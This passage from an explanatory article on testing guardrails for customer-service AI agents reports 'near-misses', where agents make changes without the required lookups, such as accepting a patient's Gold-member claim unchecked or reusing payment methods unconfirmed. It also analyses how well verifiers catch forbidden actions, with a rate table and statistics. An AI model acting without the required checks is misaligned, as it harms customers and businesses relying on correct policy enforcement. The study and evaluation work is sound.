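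When the verifier's model changes, the operator has to measure both of its error rates again. The model that writes the checklist may matter too. Kang and colleagues had Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each write a new airline checklist, then tested both with Gemini as agent and verifier. Gemini completed ten of the 26 permitted-change tasks in both of two runs with Sonnet's checklist, nine with its own, and nine with no checklist. A one-task difference doesn't show that Sonnet's checklist is better or that the two are interchangeable.

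When a policy changes, some of the tests become wrong. If the airline extends free cancellation from 24 hours to 48, cancelling the 36-hour-old ticket for free is now allowed, and an old test that requires a block would fail a correct guard. The labels on replayed conversations need the same correction. The airline must also decide whether the new rule covers tickets bought before the change, and add tests with bookings made before and after it.

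### The right outcome without the required check

Tests that grade only the outcome also fail to detect near-misses, which are correct changes an agent makes without looking up the relevant facts. Rabinovich and colleagues give the example of a clinic whose Gold members get a discount. A patient gives her customer number, says she is a Gold member, and asks for an appointment. Nearly all the agents they tried accepted her claim without opening her record. If her membership lapsed last month and she hasn't noticed, she gets a discount she isn't entitled to.

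The software that replays ToolGuard's code to find skipped lookups accepts any earlier lookup that returned the same information. For example, a search that lists available flights can replace a direct query about one flight's status.

Rabinovich and colleagues ran each of six models through 200 simulated airline conversations. Near-misses occurred in 4.0% to 8.5% of all conversations. The table gives the rate among conversations with at least one change, because many had none and so couldn't contain a near-miss.

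| Agent | Conversations with a change | Near-miss rate among them | Policy-violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT5-chat | 98 | 17.3% | 12.0% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 97 | 14.4% | 19.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 85 | 14.0% | 20.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 116 | 12.1% | 22.0% |
| GPT-oss-120b | 93 | 8.6% | 18.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72b | 144 | 8.4% | 20.7% |

GPT5-chat had the fewest detected violations but the most near-misses. An operator that counted only violations would have judged it the safest of the six models, even though it acted without checking most often. Qwen's near-miss rate is misleadingly low because the model attempted many changes it shouldn't have, which added conversations to the rate's denominator.

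Agents most often skipped the required lookup when they changed a customer's flights. They most often failed to check whether the new flight was available. In other cases, they reused the payment method from the original booking without confirming that it was still in the customer's profile. An operator can use these findings to decide which lookups to enforce first.

The measured rate of near-misses depends heavily on the code that searches the conversations. One of the researchers read about 400 conversations and found near-misses in 7% of them. Search code written by Claude Sonnet 4 found exactly the same cases. Code written by GPT5.1-Codex also found them all, but it raised so many false alarms that the apparent rate was 17% for one agent and 20% for the other. Claude Sonnet 4's perfect result is less certain than it sounds, because it rests on only about 28 near-misses and the researchers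 picked the best of four methods on the same conversations.

Results also differ between studies. In the POLICYGUARD paper, the verifier lowered GPT 5.4's near-miss rate per call on the airline tasks by almost five points. In the POLICYGUIDE paper, Kang and colleagues report a rise from 25.4% to 32.5%. The two papers used different conversations and may also have used different code to define the required lookups. Near-miss rates are therefore more useful for finding skipped lookups than for ranking guardrails.

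The method also covers only facts the agent can look up. It doesn't detect a missing confirmation from the customer or a disclosure to the wrong person, and it misses any rule that ToolGuard's code omits.

### What 24 correct refusals prove

POLICYGUARD's agents refused correctly on all 24 airline tasks that called for a refusal. It is tempting to conclude that the miss rate is close to zero. But if the true miss rate is m and the tasks are independent, the chance of no misses in n tasks is (1 − m)^n. The highest miss rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence makes this chance equal to 5%:

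m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If a system makes no mistakes on 24 forbidden requests, the operator can rule out, with 95% confidence, only a miss rate (the share of forbidden requests it wrongly carries out) above about 12%. A system that wrongly carries out one forbidden request in eight or nine would still pass such a test about once in 20 attempts. To rule out a miss rate above 1% with the same confidence, the operator needs 299 forbidden cases without a miss, and to rule out one above 0.1%, it needs almost 3,000.

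Kang and colleagues ran each of the 24 tasks four times, which makes 96 runs per agent. If those were 96 independent cases, the limit would be about 3%. But an agent that handles a request correctly once will probably do so again, so repeated runs provide much less information than new requests would. Testing three agents on the same tasks doesn't add new requests either.

There is even less evidence about the verifier itself, because a good agent refuses most forbidden requests unaided and the check rarely has anything to catch. On the refusal tasks, Sonnet 4.6 proposed four changes and its verifier blocked three, which gives a 95% interval of 30% to 95% for the share it would catch. GPT 5.4's verifier blocked all 14 proposed changes, which is compatible with a true catch rate as low as 79%.

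An operator can test the check by giving it forbidden calls directly, without waiting for the agent to make a mistake. A few hundred real conversations, each with a forbidden call inserted at a plausible point, would test the check far more thoroughly than 24 complete tasks. The inserted mistakes may be easier to spot than the agent's own, so the operator should add every real violation it finds later to the test set.

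Even a large test shows only how the check handles requests like the ones in it. Three thousand variations on late cancellations wouldn't show how it handles a booking with one sick passenger and one healthy one.

### The Sinch survey

Benchmarks can't measure how often companies have had to withdraw an agent. The widely cited figure comes from *Production is where the real story starts* (2026) by Sinch, which sells communications services to businesses. It reports that 74% of the organisations with an AI agent in customer communications had shut one down or rolled it back. The share was 81% among those that described their guardrails as fully mature.

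Sinch's *About “The AI Production Paradox” research* (2026) describes a survey of 2,527 managers and executives at organisations with at least 1,000 employees, in ten countries and six industries. Sinch commissioned and paid for the survey but says it had no part in recruiting respondents, who came from a third-party panel. About 62% of respondents had an agent in production, so the 74% figure is based on roughly 1,570 answers.

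The question was whether the organisation had *ever* rolled back or shut down a deployed agent because of a governance failure. A bank that withdrew one of its twenty agents for an afternoon in 2024 would answer yes. The 74% is therefore the share of organisations that answered yes, and doesn't measure how many agents fail or how many customers received wrong answers. The most common reason for a rollback or shutdown was exposure of personal or customer data (31%), followed by hallucinations or risk to the brand (22%) and the inability to trace what had happened (16%).

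Sinch attributes the 81% not to guardrails failing to work but to better monitoring, which it says lets organisations with mature guardrails notice failures that others miss. Daniel Morris, its chief product officer, told ITPro (*AI agents aren’t cutting it in customer service*) that such organisations are "seeing failures sooner". In Sinch's *The AI Production Paradox* (2026), technical leaders reported rollbacks more often than business leaders did (77% against 69%). This fits Sinch's explanation, since it suggests that the answer depends partly on how close the respondent is to the system.

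Other explanations fit equally well. An organisation may have built strong guardrails because it had to withdraw an agent. Organisations with mature guardrails may also have run more agents, or run them for longer, and so had more chances to withdraw one. Sinch's data on financial services suggest this second explanation, since the firms there with the most mature guardrails were also the furthest along in deployment. Yet the industry's overall rollback rate was 69%, five points below the average, so more mature guardrails don't always go with more rollbacks.

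A careful company may also withdraw an agent over a problem that another would tolerate. Respondents judged for themselves whether their guardrails were "fully mature", and some may have overrated them. Confidence seems to have been a poor guide in this survey, since 75% of the respondents who felt at least somewhat confident that their organisation was ready for such agents had still experienced a rollback.

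The survey can't show which explanation is right, because it counted rollbacks and not mistakes. To test the monitoring explanation, outsiders would have to count the violations in random samples of conversations, drawn the same way from organisations with strong and weak guardrails. If Sinch is right, the organisations with strong guardrails would have fewer violations despite their more frequent rollbacks.

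Sinch argues that the underlying problem is often communications infrastructure, which it sells. Its main evidence is a correlation of 0.52 between satisfaction with that infrastructure and confidence in the deployment. But Sinch also finds that confidence isn't associated with fewer rollbacks, so the correlation is weak evidence that better infrastructure would prevent them. Sinch attributes hallucinations to models and prompts, and accepts that no investment in infrastructure will prevent them.

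In Sinch's survey, 84% of engineering teams spend at least half their time building guardrails and safety controls, and teams with agents in production spend more time on this than teams that haven't launched yet. These figures are managers' estimates, not records of hours. But even if the true share is much lower, an operator that budgets only for the extra cent per conversation will leave out the people who write the rules, label the blocks and repeat the tests.
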